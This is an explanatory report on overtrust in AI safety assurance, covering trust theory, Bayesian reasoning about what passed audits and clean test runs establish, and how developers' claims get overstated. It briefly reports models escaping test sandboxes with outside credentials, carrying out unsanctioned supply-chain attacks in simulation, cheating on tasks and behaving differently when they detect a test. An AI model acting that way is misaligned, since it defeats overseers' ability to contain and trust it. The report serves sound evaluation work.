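# Overtrust in AI Safety Assurance by Regulators, Auditors and the Public

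## Trust, reliance and safety assurance

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems publish claims about how dangerous those systems are and how well the company has contained the danger, and outside bodies check some of those claims. Safety assurance is the claims, evidence and outside checks offered to justify confidence that an AI system, or its developer, is safe enough. Very few of the people who act on an assurance could repeat the work behind it. A hospital that buys an AI system has no laboratory for testing it against attacks, and an official who must decide whether to intervene may have no access to the model. They rely on others' judgment for at least part of the answer, which can lead to overtrust, meaning confidence or reliance greater than the evidence for an assurance warrants.

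NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that in late September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a document, unveiled by President Trump, pledging among other things to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The pledge is voluntary, but if the companies keep it, outside checks will become more common. More people will soon hear that somebody independent has looked at a model, and they will have to decide how much to rely on that check.

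### From a developer's report to a newspaper reader

In its safety overview for the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote that the model meets the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also listed protections it had added, such as stricter isolation, encryption of the model's saved copies, and monitoring of everything the model does, including its written reasoning.

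SecureBio, an outside nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, assessed Astra before its public release. NPR reported the conditions of the assessment from SecureBio's own disclosure. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and ultimately received four days.

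The case up to this point is real. Suppose that a regulator then cites SecureBio's assessment when explaining why it has not intervened, and that a newspaper reader learns from the story that Astra was "independently tested". By then, most of what anyone knew about the model's safety would be missing from the account, with some lost each time it was passed on.

OpenAI's staff know which safety tests they ran, under what settings, and which came out badly, while readers of a published report know only what the company chose to print. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation or lets an outsider tell whether the company softened or withheld negative findings. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard to narrow this gap for chemical and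 biological tests. Developers following it would disclose what each evaluation tests, how the testers conducted it, and how the result informed the company's decisions.

SecureBio's field is biology, but the first item in OpenAI's overview concerns hacking and the protections against it. A biology assessment, however good, adds no evidence for the claim about isolation. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging the risk of a whole system or company from one component examined alone.

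The regulator can easily cite the assessment without mentioning that it lasted four days, compared with 20 in the standard, or that its scope was narrowed. SecureBio disclosed these conditions, so a careful official could pass them on, but an official could also write only that "SecureBio assessed the model." The date can be left out too, and it matters because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

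On 28 September 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an evaluation of Astra. It found that, in simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had. A newspaper reader who learns only that a government institute tested Astra cannot tell whether the tests found problems.

Actual retellings lose detail in much the same way. An article from the think tank CEPA describes AISI as the only non-American body "given access to judge its safety" when Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos. According to the same article, the institute published a warning within the week that Mythos could hack into previously secure critical infrastructure, which is a finding about one capability. In October 2026 the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was conducting "rigorous evaluations of the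 latest generation of models". He named Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* noted that the announcement did not specify all the models. Weeks earlier, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) had relayed reports that the institute would not get the newest models from those two companies. A listener could not tell from the minister's sentence whether it covered those models.

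Everyone in this chain who acts on an assurance is a relying party, including the auditor, who often has to rely on information from the company. The loss of detail along the chain can also lead to too little confidence. A thorough six-month audit and a four-day one are both described as "independently tested", so a reader who has learned to discount the phrase will undervalue the thorough one.

### Trust without reliance, and reliance without trust

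In this report, trust means a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects it to be competent and well-intentioned. The definition is adapted from *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which adds that this willingness holds whether or not one can monitor or control the other party. The paper also distinguishes trust, which is the willingness to take a risk, from actually taking it.

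Mayer and colleagues propose that, besides a person's general readiness to trust, trust depends mostly on three qualities the person perceives in the other party. Ability is skill within a specific domain, so a company with excellent engineers may still know little about biological weapons. Benevolence is a wish to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trusting person accepts, and people judge it partly by whether someone's actions match their words. A party can have one of these qualities and lack another. An evaluator might have first-rate scientists but need the developer's goodwill to stay in business, which is a reason to rate its ability above its independence.

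Mayer and colleagues describe perceptions of trustworthiness. This report uses the word to mean the competence, honesty and reliability that a party actually has, whether or not anyone trusts it. Overtrust occurs when people perceive a party as more trustworthy than it is.

Applying this model to AI companies requires some caution. Mayer and colleagues built it for one individual's trust in another inside an organisation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise treats trust between persons as the dominant paradigm, with trust in institutions as one of several extensions. It is not obvious what benevolence means in a corporation. One of the model's predictions still seems useful. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship, when people have had few dealings with the other party and depend on what third parties tell them. Most of the public never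 gets beyond that stage with an AI developer, which would help to explain why an outside auditor's word might influence them.

Reliance means acting on an assurance, whether by approving, buying, using, or deciding not to check. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of how people use automated machinery, emphasises that reliance is a behaviour and trust is an attitude. It borrows a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine but leave it off because switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect whether people rely on a machine, regardless of how much they trust it.

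People can also rely on AI companies without trusting them. A hospital manager might tell a pollster that she does not trust AI companies at all. But her hospital needs transcription software, every product on the market runs on a model from one of a few developers, and she has neither the staff nor the access to test any of them. She reads that the model "underwent third-party evaluation" and signs the contract. The survey records her distrust, but she now relies almost completely on a company she does not trust. Mayer and colleagues say that a lack of alternatives can produce cooperation without trust. They also describe safer cases, in which an outside authority will punish the other party for deceit, so the person cooperating runs little risk. The hospital manager has no such protection and is as exposed as if she had trusted the company completely.

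A regulator can be sceptical of a developer and still depend on its word because it lacks the power or the staff to check. Other people rely on a developer without ever having thought about whether to trust it. Mayer and colleagues cite the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who reserved "trust" for cases where someone recognises a risk and accepts it, and used "confidence" for cases where the person considers no alternative. Many chatbot users probably have confidence in Luhmann's sense, and when asked about trust, they may give an opinion that had no effect on their behaviour.

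Stated confidence and behaviour need separate measurement because surveys cannot establish how much people rely on an assurance, nor sales figures what buyers believe.

### Calibration and its two failures

Lee and See begin with accidents in which people relied too much on automation. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 failed to take manual control even as it crashed the aircraft. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Lee and See contrast these cases with paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. They define calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them.

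Nobody knows how safe a frontier model is in the way that engineers know an autopilot's limits, so we have to judge reliance on a safety assurance by the evidence for it. Reliance is calibrated when it rises and falls with the strength of that evidence. A person can therefore overtrust a system that turns out to be perfectly safe. If the manager signed only on the basis of a four-day test in another field, she relied on the assurance more than the evidence justified, even if the system proves safe.

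Two further terms from Lee and See help describe how trust goes wrong. Resolution is how finely trust responds to differences in capability. In assurance, someone who feels equally reassured by four days of testing and by 20 has poor resolution, even if their average level of trust is about right. Functional specificity is the extent to which trust attaches to particular functions rather than to the whole system. Trust lacks this specificity when a reader takes a biology result as reassurance about hacking.

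Undue distrust is confidence or reliance lower than the evidence warrants, and it is an error in the same sense as overtrust. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure that test results reveal much outside the specific settings of the test. He also said there is now fairly strong evidence that when current AI systems cheat on a task, they are not doing so in pursuit of some very long-term goal beyond it. Someone who considered only the first remark would be ignoring real information. Undue distrust also does harm, because people refuse useful systems and auditors gain nothing by being careful.

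Complacency means checking less or taking fewer precautions because one believes someone else is managing the risk. It overlaps with overtrust but is not the same. A buyer who has never run her own tests may overtrust an audit, but she has not become complacent, because she had no tests to cut. Another buyer may drop her own tests after learning that a rigorous audit checks the same things, and that could be sensible, since auditors exist partly to spare other people the work. Cutting back does harm when the other party is managing less of the risk than she believes. Trust does not always lead to complacency, since some people trust an institution and continue to scrutinise it, which researchers call critical trust.

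### Why more trust is the wrong aim

In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that trust has value for those who give it only when it goes to someone who deserves it. She therefore rejects raising public trust as the purpose of assurance, though companies and governments often talk as if it were. Her examples include both misplaced trust and misplaced distrust: professionals entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, and parents refused the MMR vaccine and so risked measles for their own and other people's children. More trust would have made the first group's mistake worse. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill says the proper aim is trust "intelligently placed and intelligently refused".

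On this view, an audit is worthwhile because it provides evidence of whether the audited party is trustworthy. O'Neill says systems of accountability should give institutions a reason to behave well and give non-experts something they can use in deciding whom to trust. A system can do one without the other. In her example of medical consent forms, the doctors are probably trustworthy, but the form is too complicated for the patient to learn anything from it. Simple measures can also mislead. School league tables are easy to read because they treat exam marks in every subject as equivalent, which goes well beyond the evidence. The phrase "independently tested" is also easy to understand but goes beyond the evidence.

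O'Neill also criticises opinion polls. In 2007 an Ipsos MORI poll found that 90% of British respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists. She says such figures describe attitudes to whole professions and cannot show whether a particular doctor or journalist deserves to be believed. She calls the empirical study of trust "largely a distraction", which seems too strong where overtrust is the question. Overtrust is a mismatch between what people believe or do and what the evidence supports, so finding it requires studying both. Her point does hold against anyone who cites high trust in an auditor as proof that the auditor is good, or falling trust as proof that something has gone wrong, since trust ought to fall when closer scrutiny uncovers real faults.

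### The forms assurance takes, and who gives it

Developers write much of the assurance themselves. A system card is a report that often accompanies a new model and mentions its evaluation results, though NPR found that it can give little detail about how testers reached them. A risk report describes more broadly the dangers a developer's models pose and how far its safeguards reduce them. A safety case takes a more demanding form. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, laid out so that a critic can challenge each step.

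In a model evaluation, the developer or an outsider gives the model questions or scenarios and analyses its responses, either to learn what it can do or to find bad behaviour. An organisational audit examines the company behind the model. Brundage and colleagues want these audits to cover information security, the company's internal use of its own models and how it makes safety decisions. They also propose graded assurance levels so that readers know how much confidence an audit supports. Certification is an outside body's statement that a product or organisation meets a stated standard, usually shown to the public as a label.

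"Auditor" here means any outside body that checks a developer's safety claims or practices. Those that mainly test models are usually called "evaluators". The field is small. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told NPR that he estimates it has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Many of the best known are nonprofits, such as SecureBio and METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). SecureBio says that it aims to give decision-makers comprehensive and reliable information about a model, and that it applies published principles to every assessment. Commercial firms have begun to enter the field. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that the consultancy Accenture would supply embedded evaluators, who work inside Anthropic with access much like an employee's. Academics and civil society groups also test models.

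Governments have their own testers, such as Britain's AISI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that AISI is not a regulator. Such bodies are easy to mistake for regulators. AISI's work has depended on companies' voluntary cooperation, which does not guarantee that anyone will act when its assessment of a model differs from the developer's.

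Each of these bodies also needs outsiders to believe it. The Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* calls for professional standards, public registers and disciplinary procedures for assurers. Those would help, but someone would have to run the registers and hear the complaints, and outsiders would have to judge that body too. A lecture on trust hosted by the University of Cambridge finds no complete answer to the old question of who guards the guardians, since "trust is needed precisely because all guarantees are incomplete".

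## How much a passed audit should change belief

Suppose an auditor checks AI models for one serious flaw, such as a way around the safeguards that a moderately skilled attacker could find. Of every 1,000 models audited, 200 have the flaw. The auditor finds it in 60% of those and mistakenly reports it in 10% of the other 800. That means 800 models pass, and 80 of them have the flaw. Passing the audit therefore lowers the chance that a model has the flaw from 20% to 10%.

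In a hypothetical example, an auditor tests 1,000 models, 200 of which have a certain flaw. The auditor catches 120 of the flawed models and passes the other 80. It also wrongly fails 80 of the 800 sound models and passes the other 720. In total, 800 models pass and 80 of them have the flaw, so a pass lowers the chance of a flaw from 20% to 10%. The same method works with other figures.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives the amount by which a passed audit should change belief. Its first input is the prior, π, the probability, estimated before the audit, that the system has a serious flaw. The second is the detection rate, d, the probability that the audit finds a serious flaw when one is present. The third is the false-alarm rate, f, the probability that the audit reports a serious flaw when there is none.

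$$P(\text{flaw}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

A reader who hears about the same pass but assumes that expert auditors catch 95% of serious flaws would use the formula to calculate a 1.4% chance of a flaw. The evidence supports 10%, and the gap between the two figures is the reader's overtrust. It comes entirely from overestimating the detection rate, since the other two inputs are correct. A reader who dismisses the audit as theatre and stays at 20% makes the opposite error of undue distrust.

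Whether the gap changes a decision depends on the stakes. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) gives a rule for acting on a partial check: accept only when the chance that the thing checked is sound is at least L/(V+L), where V is the benefit of accepting something sound and L is the loss from accepting something flawed. A hospital that would lose 19 times as much from a flawed system as it would gain from a sound one needs to be at least 95% sure the system is sound. After one passed audit it can be only 90% sure, so it should not accept the system. But a manager who assumes the audit catches 95% of flawed systems believes the figure is 98.6% and accepts it.

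A low false-alarm rate has little effect on what a pass means. Cutting it from 10% to zero would lower the chance of a flaw after a pass only from 10% to 9.1%. The rate matters more when auditors flag many sound systems. In an experiment in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged cases and 17 of 49 sound ones. With a 20% prior chance of a flaw, a pass at those rates would leave about a 15% chance.

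Detection also depends on how much there is to check. Bańka and Chudziak consider a document that is equally likely to be entirely correct or to contain two false claims. A checker who never makes mistakes picks five claims at random. If the document has 10 claims, a clean result raises the chance that it is sound from 50% to about 82%. If it has 80, the chance rises only to 53%, because the checker now misses both false claims 88% of the time. To get back to 80%, the checker would have to examine 40 of the 80. Simulated audits of claims with known labels matched these predictions, which confirms the arithmetic but does not show how well real auditors perform. A clean audit should likewise become weaker evidence when a model gains new tools and uses while its auditors still get one week.

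### A second audit

If a second auditor with the same rates examines the 800 models that passed, 32 of the 80 flawed models and 648 of the 720 sound ones pass again. The chance that one of these models is flawed falls to 32 in 680, or about 4.7%, so the hospital can now sign.

That result assumes that the audits are independent, in the sense that when a model has the flaw, the first auditor missing it does not change the chance that the second will miss it too. Two firms with different owners and no financial ties may still fail this condition if they run the same battery of attacks. If the second auditor has exactly the same blind spots as the first and makes the same false alarms, all 800 models pass again and the chance of a flaw stays at 10%. If the two shared only their blind spots, a second pass would raise the chance slightly, to 11%, because the second audit would remove some sound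 models and no flawed ones.

Most pairs of audits presumably fall between these extremes. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) uses a formula for the chance that an AI system and an AI auditor both miss a flaw, and it also applies to two auditors. If each auditor misses a flaw with probability p and their misses have correlation ρ, both miss it with probability p² + ρp(1−p). In the example, a correlation of 0.5 raises the chance of a double miss from 16% to 28%. If false alarms are correlated to the same degree, two passes leave a 7.6% chance of a flaw, so the second audit lowers that chance by about half as much as an independent audit would.

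Engineers met this problem decades ago when they tried to make software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program. Knight and Leveson found that 27 independently written versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent (recounted in Ghanem and Al-Bander). In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss one reason, which applies even to teams that share nothing. Some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, this suggests that the input is hard and that the next version will probably fail on it too. Likewise, a flaw that one competent audit team misses is probably harder to find than the average flaw. The 4.7% is therefore best read as optimistic, even for two auditors who have never met.

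When the checkers are AI models, their agreement can be very weak evidence. The nine language models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) carried about as much information as 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that a panel of ten is equivalent to 3.51 independent judges and finds that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed does not remove the shared errors. Both panels did general language tasks, so the exact figures may not carry over to safety audits. Adding more judges also has a limited effect. If the correlation between every pair is 0.5, a panel of any size carries no more information than two independent judges.

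### Publishing the best of three results

Auditor shopping is when a company looks for the auditor most likely to give a favourable result. In a simple version, the company hires three independent auditors, all with the rates in the example, and publishes one pass if it gets any. A flawed model then fails to get a pass only if all three auditors catch it, which happens 21.6% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). About 157 of the 200 flawed models get at least one pass, as do 799 of the 800 sound ones. The chance that a model with a published pass is flawed is therefore about 16%, but a reader who does not know about the other two audits thinks it is 10%. With ten auditors the chance rises to 19.9%, so the pass carries almost no information, because 20% of the models were flawed to begin with.

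The 16% is an average over all the models that a company could put through this process, and the chance of a flaw in a particular model depends on its unpublished results. That chance is about 2% if all three auditors passed the model and 80% if only one did, but the reader sees a single pass either way. This happens without any auditor being dishonest or careless, and a published pass would be even weaker evidence if the company could also tell in advance which auditors were lenient.

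### What a run of clean tests can establish

Many evaluations consist of repeated trials, in which a tester tries to make a model do something harmful and counts how often it does. If the true rate of harmful behavior per trial is p, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1−p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the rate when none is seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this formula to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

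300 clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%. At the 1% rate, a model that receives a million similar requests a day would fail 10,000 times a day. Lowering that upper limit to one in a million takes three million clean trials.

The bound also holds only for conditions like those of the test. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, calculate that 4,602 uses without failure justify 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000. This assumes that testers draw their cases with the same probabilities as in real use and recognise every failure. Both conditions are hard to meet with AI models. Attackers look for inputs that testers left out, graders can mistake a harmful answer for a harmless one, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. The trials also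 have to be independent, so 300 rewordings of one prompt provide far less evidence than 300 independent trials.

Littlewood and Strigini made the classic argument that failure-free tests can establish little when the required reliability is very high. The regulatory target for civil aircraft was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Under their model, an observer who knows only that a program has run for some number of hours without failing should give it an even chance of running that long again. An even chance of a billion more hours without failure would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing, which is more than 100,000 years.

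An observer who starts with a strong prior can become confident in a program after less testing. But in one worked example, someone who wants to conclude after 1,000 failure-free hours that a program has an even chance of lasting a million hours must have given it a 46% chance before the test began. The test adds only four percentage points, so the conclusion is only as good as the reasons for the initial belief.

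A good track record is a reason for confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini show that it supports less than people might expect. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer began with no knowledge of how reliable it was, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n+1)/(n+2). Eight successes give 90%. This assumes that the next product is like the earlier ones, which is doubtful when a developer's new models can do things that the old ones could not.

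In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny that their earlier paper proposed a fixed limit on what testing can achieve, though it is easy to misread that way. They note that cheaper computing had since made far longer tests possible. As tests grow longer, they add, the main doubt becomes whether the test equipment and the judgement of what counts as a failure can be trusted.

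### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayes' rule requires a prior, and experts find it very hard to give a complete one. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial one. In the version by Bishop and colleagues, the expert makes a single statement, such as "I am 99% confident that this system fails in at most one use in 2,000." The method then calculates the worst result across all priors that fit the statement.

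Before any testing, the worst case is that the system fails once in 2,000 uses if the expert is right and every time if the expert is wrong. The average risk is then just over 1% per use, nearly all of it from the expert's 1% of doubt. Clean tests lower this risk quickly, because the first one rules out a system that always fails, and the bad possibilities that remain are milder. After 50 clean uses, the worst-case risk falls to about one in 1,750. It never falls below one in 2,000, however many clean uses follow, because the expert hasn't said how likely a lower failure rate is. An expert willing to give some probability to the system having no faults can eventually claim a lower risk.

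The 3/n rule would put the upper limit after 50 clean trials at 6%, about a hundred times higher. The 6% is a confidence limit and the other figure is an average risk, but most of the difference comes from the expert's prior confidence. Similarly, Bloomfield and Rushby write in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that someone already 95% confident that a system has no critical faults can expect, after n clean hours, about ten times n more. That expectation is justified only if there were good grounds for the 95%.

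The same reasoning applies to very strong safety claims. In *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) look at systems that have just received approval. Suppose a developer claims a failure rate of one in a billion, assessors are 99% confident in the claim, and the rate would be at most one in 1,000 if the claim were wrong. The upper bound on average risk is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times worse than the claim. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong, so claiming one in a trillion instead would make almost no difference. Bishop and his colleagues want companies and regulators to study how often past safety claims were wrong, and how badly.

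In the running example, suppose a sound model gives a dangerous answer once in a million uses and a flawed model does so once in 1,000. After one pass, the average risk is about one in 10,000. A reader who assumes the audit catches 95% of flawed models would estimate about one in 68,000, and one who treats the pass as proof that the model is sound would estimate one in a million.

Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, suggests limiting the damage from a false safety claim with backup claims, weaker statements that would hold even if the main one were false. For an AI model, that might mean evidence that monitoring would catch most misuse even if the safeguards failed. A backup claim would be unnecessary if everyone could be certain of the main one, but Strigini thinks regulators are right to want it anyway.

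Critics of conservatism make some good points. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", since a cautious bound can backfire when used in further calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when people combine several 3/n bounds. Presenting worst-case figures as best estimates would produce undue distrust. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) also stresses that a prior that is cautious for one claim may not be cautious for another.

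### When nobody knows the inputs

Nobody knows what share of frontier models have serious flaws, or what share of those flaws an audit catches. Frontier models also lack the long operating records that aircraft and reactors have. A precise percentage built on guesses could itself cause overtrust. Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect oppose assigning any probabilities to design faults, because they think doing so dangerously tempts people to delude themselves. The two reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it, and that even disputes over which assurance practices work best are about how often approved systems fail.

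One response is to produce the numbers in a better way. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes a variant of the Delphi method, a structured way of pooling expert judgement, that replaces the experts with language models. Other people can reproduce the result, but it can still be wrong, and the evidence on shared errors among language models is a reason for caution.

Another response is to calculate with ranges. If the false-alarm rate is held at 10%, the chance of a flaw after a pass varies with the other two inputs as follows.

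| Chance of a flaw before the audit | 30% detection | 60% detection | 90% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.9% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 16% | 10% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 44% | 31% | 10% |

The results range from under 1% to 44%, so anyone who quotes a single figure for a real frontier model claims to know more than they do. But whatever the prior probability of a flaw, a pass cannot cut it by a factor of ten unless the audit detects at least 90% of flaws. Someone who becomes ten times less worried after a four-day test is therefore assuming a detection rate of at least 90%, and we can ask what supports that assumption without first agreeing on the prior.

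As long as auditors flag flawed models more often than sound ones, a pass picked from three audit results is weaker evidence than a pass from the only audit that took place, whatever the prior. Passes from two audits with the same blind spots are also weaker evidence than passes from two independent audits with the same error rates. A reader who gives equal weight to both cases in either pair is miscalibrated about at least one of them, even if nobody can say by how much.

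Regulators can also accept a weaker claim that is easier to support. Bishop and colleagues describe how Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in the early 1990s. The software that would shut the reactor down in an emergency was originally supposed to fail in no more than one demand in 10,000, but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. The regulators accepted the weaker claim, and extensive testing after licensing supported it.

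## What developers' safety claims establish

The claim about Sizewell B's software was a number, so the experts who doubted it could name a weaker figure they would accept. AI developers usually state their conclusions in words. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released on 22 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". Misalignment occurs when a model pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer did not intend. How much weight "low" deserves depends on the exact claim behind it, the evidence, the conditions in which testers gathered it, who else checked it, and what nobody has checked. Examining these factors gives rather different results for two of the card's conclusions.

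### Is Claude speeding up Anthropic's research?

If AI models greatly speed up the work of building their successors, everyone has less time to find the dangers in each new one. Anthropic claims that Opus 5.5 is far from substituting for its scientists and engineers, and that the company's own data show no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its model development. The second claim is narrower than it looks, because it would still be true if development were 1.8 times as fast as before, had doubled in speed only last month, or had doubled partly because of new staff.

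The evidence is largely Anthropic's own, but the company says external testing produced consistent findings. METR (2026) did some of that testing. Its capability tests consisted of five tasks run over 10 business days. METR worked unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it. METR states that it was collecting evidence about research ability, not trying to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Its findings can therefore fairly be called consistent, but they do not verify the claim about the threshold.

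Six weeks later METR published a much deeper study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks a small team reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Taking 80% of the increase gives a rough speed-up from AI of 1.7 times, or 1.4 to 2.4 across METR's interval.

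So Anthropic's claim may well have been true, but a reader who took it to mean that AI made little difference to the company's research would have been badly wrong. METR's figure is uncertain too. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

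METR had the best access of any checker. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic's August report that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Four days after the review came out, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and again decided that its model did not trigger the threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, disputes that decision but accepts Anthropic's conclusion on biological weapons and, tentatively, its "low" rating for misalignment.

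### What "low" misalignment risk rests on

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, supports the misalignment rating with a long argument organised much like a safety case, with eight main claims and many subsidiary ones. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to exist unnoticed, and that its protections would probably limit the harm from most other kinds of misalignment. If pervasive misalignment did exist unnoticed, Anthropic claims only that mitigation of catastrophic harm is "somewhat likely". Someone who reads only the word "low" in a system card will not see this qualification.

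The evidence for Opus 5.5's safety includes an automated behavioural audit, which puts the model through thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model to date. Anthropic also ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a model away from other systems. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. This is a large improvement on a hard test, and it counts as evidence even though Anthropic ran the test.

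Anthropic's safety claims about Opus 5.5 have less outside confirmation than the launch announcement might suggest. Anthropic writes in the announcement that external evaluators, including METR and Frontier Design, tested the model before release, and in the next sentence reports the result of its own behavioural audit. Both statements are true, but a reader could easily conclude from them that METR had vouched for the model's alignment. METR says that its summary does not attempt to assess whether Opus 5.5 has any particular alignment properties. Models can also sometimes detect when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use.

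### How true statements invite false conclusions

Anthropic writes that it has "not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak" in Opus 5.5. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The value of Anthropic's statement depends on how hard people looked for one. Whether Opus 5.5 is safer than Opus 5 depends on what it is used for, because in longer conversations it did better on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations.

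A developer can report selectively without hiding anything. The launch announcement for Opus 5.5 leads with the model's record score on the behavioural audit. The system card also reports that, when tested as an agent that writes code or operates a computer, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. The card is public but long, and the announcement probably has many more readers.

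That bad result may overstate the danger in ordinary use, because Anthropic ran the agent tests without the additional safeguards it applies in production. Quoting it as the public product's refusal rate is the same mistake as treating a good laboratory score as a fact about deployment.

Developers sometimes say themselves that a result will not carry over. In a simulated influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 trained to be helpful without the usual safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model calls the result inconclusive because the test appears saturated, meaning that scores are too near the top to be informative, and because the people the model tried to influence were simulated. Both are good reasons, but Anthropic ran the test, set the threshold and decided what the score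 meant. Simulated targets would also be just as much of a problem if the score had been reassuring.

Developers can also change the thresholds. Anthropic places Opus 5.5 below CB-2, its threshold for the ability to help create novel chemical or biological weapons. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz objects that the threshold used to cover models that could significantly help people planning such weapons, but now covers only those that can functionally substitute for scarce human experts. He calls the new threshold strictly harder to reach, and complains that Anthropic described the change as a revision in its policy but as a clarification in the Opus 4.8 system card. Anthropic's reason, which may be right, is that rare expert talent is the limiting factor in developing novel weapons. Even so, "below CB-2" now supports a weaker conclusion than before, and a regulator comparing system cards from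 different months could miss the difference.

HireVue is an older example of a company claiming more than its auditor had checked. It sells software that assesses job applicants, sometimes from recorded interviews. In January 2021 it announced the results of an audit by ORCAA, a firm founded by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, and quoted the finding that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". ORCAA had examined only one use, a ready-made assessment for people early in their careers. Alex Engler, a Brookings Institution researcher who read the audit, objected that it did not examine the practices that critics had attacked, such as the analysis of applicants' faces, and that it could not show that all of HireVue's assessments were unbiased.

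### Safety scores that measure capability

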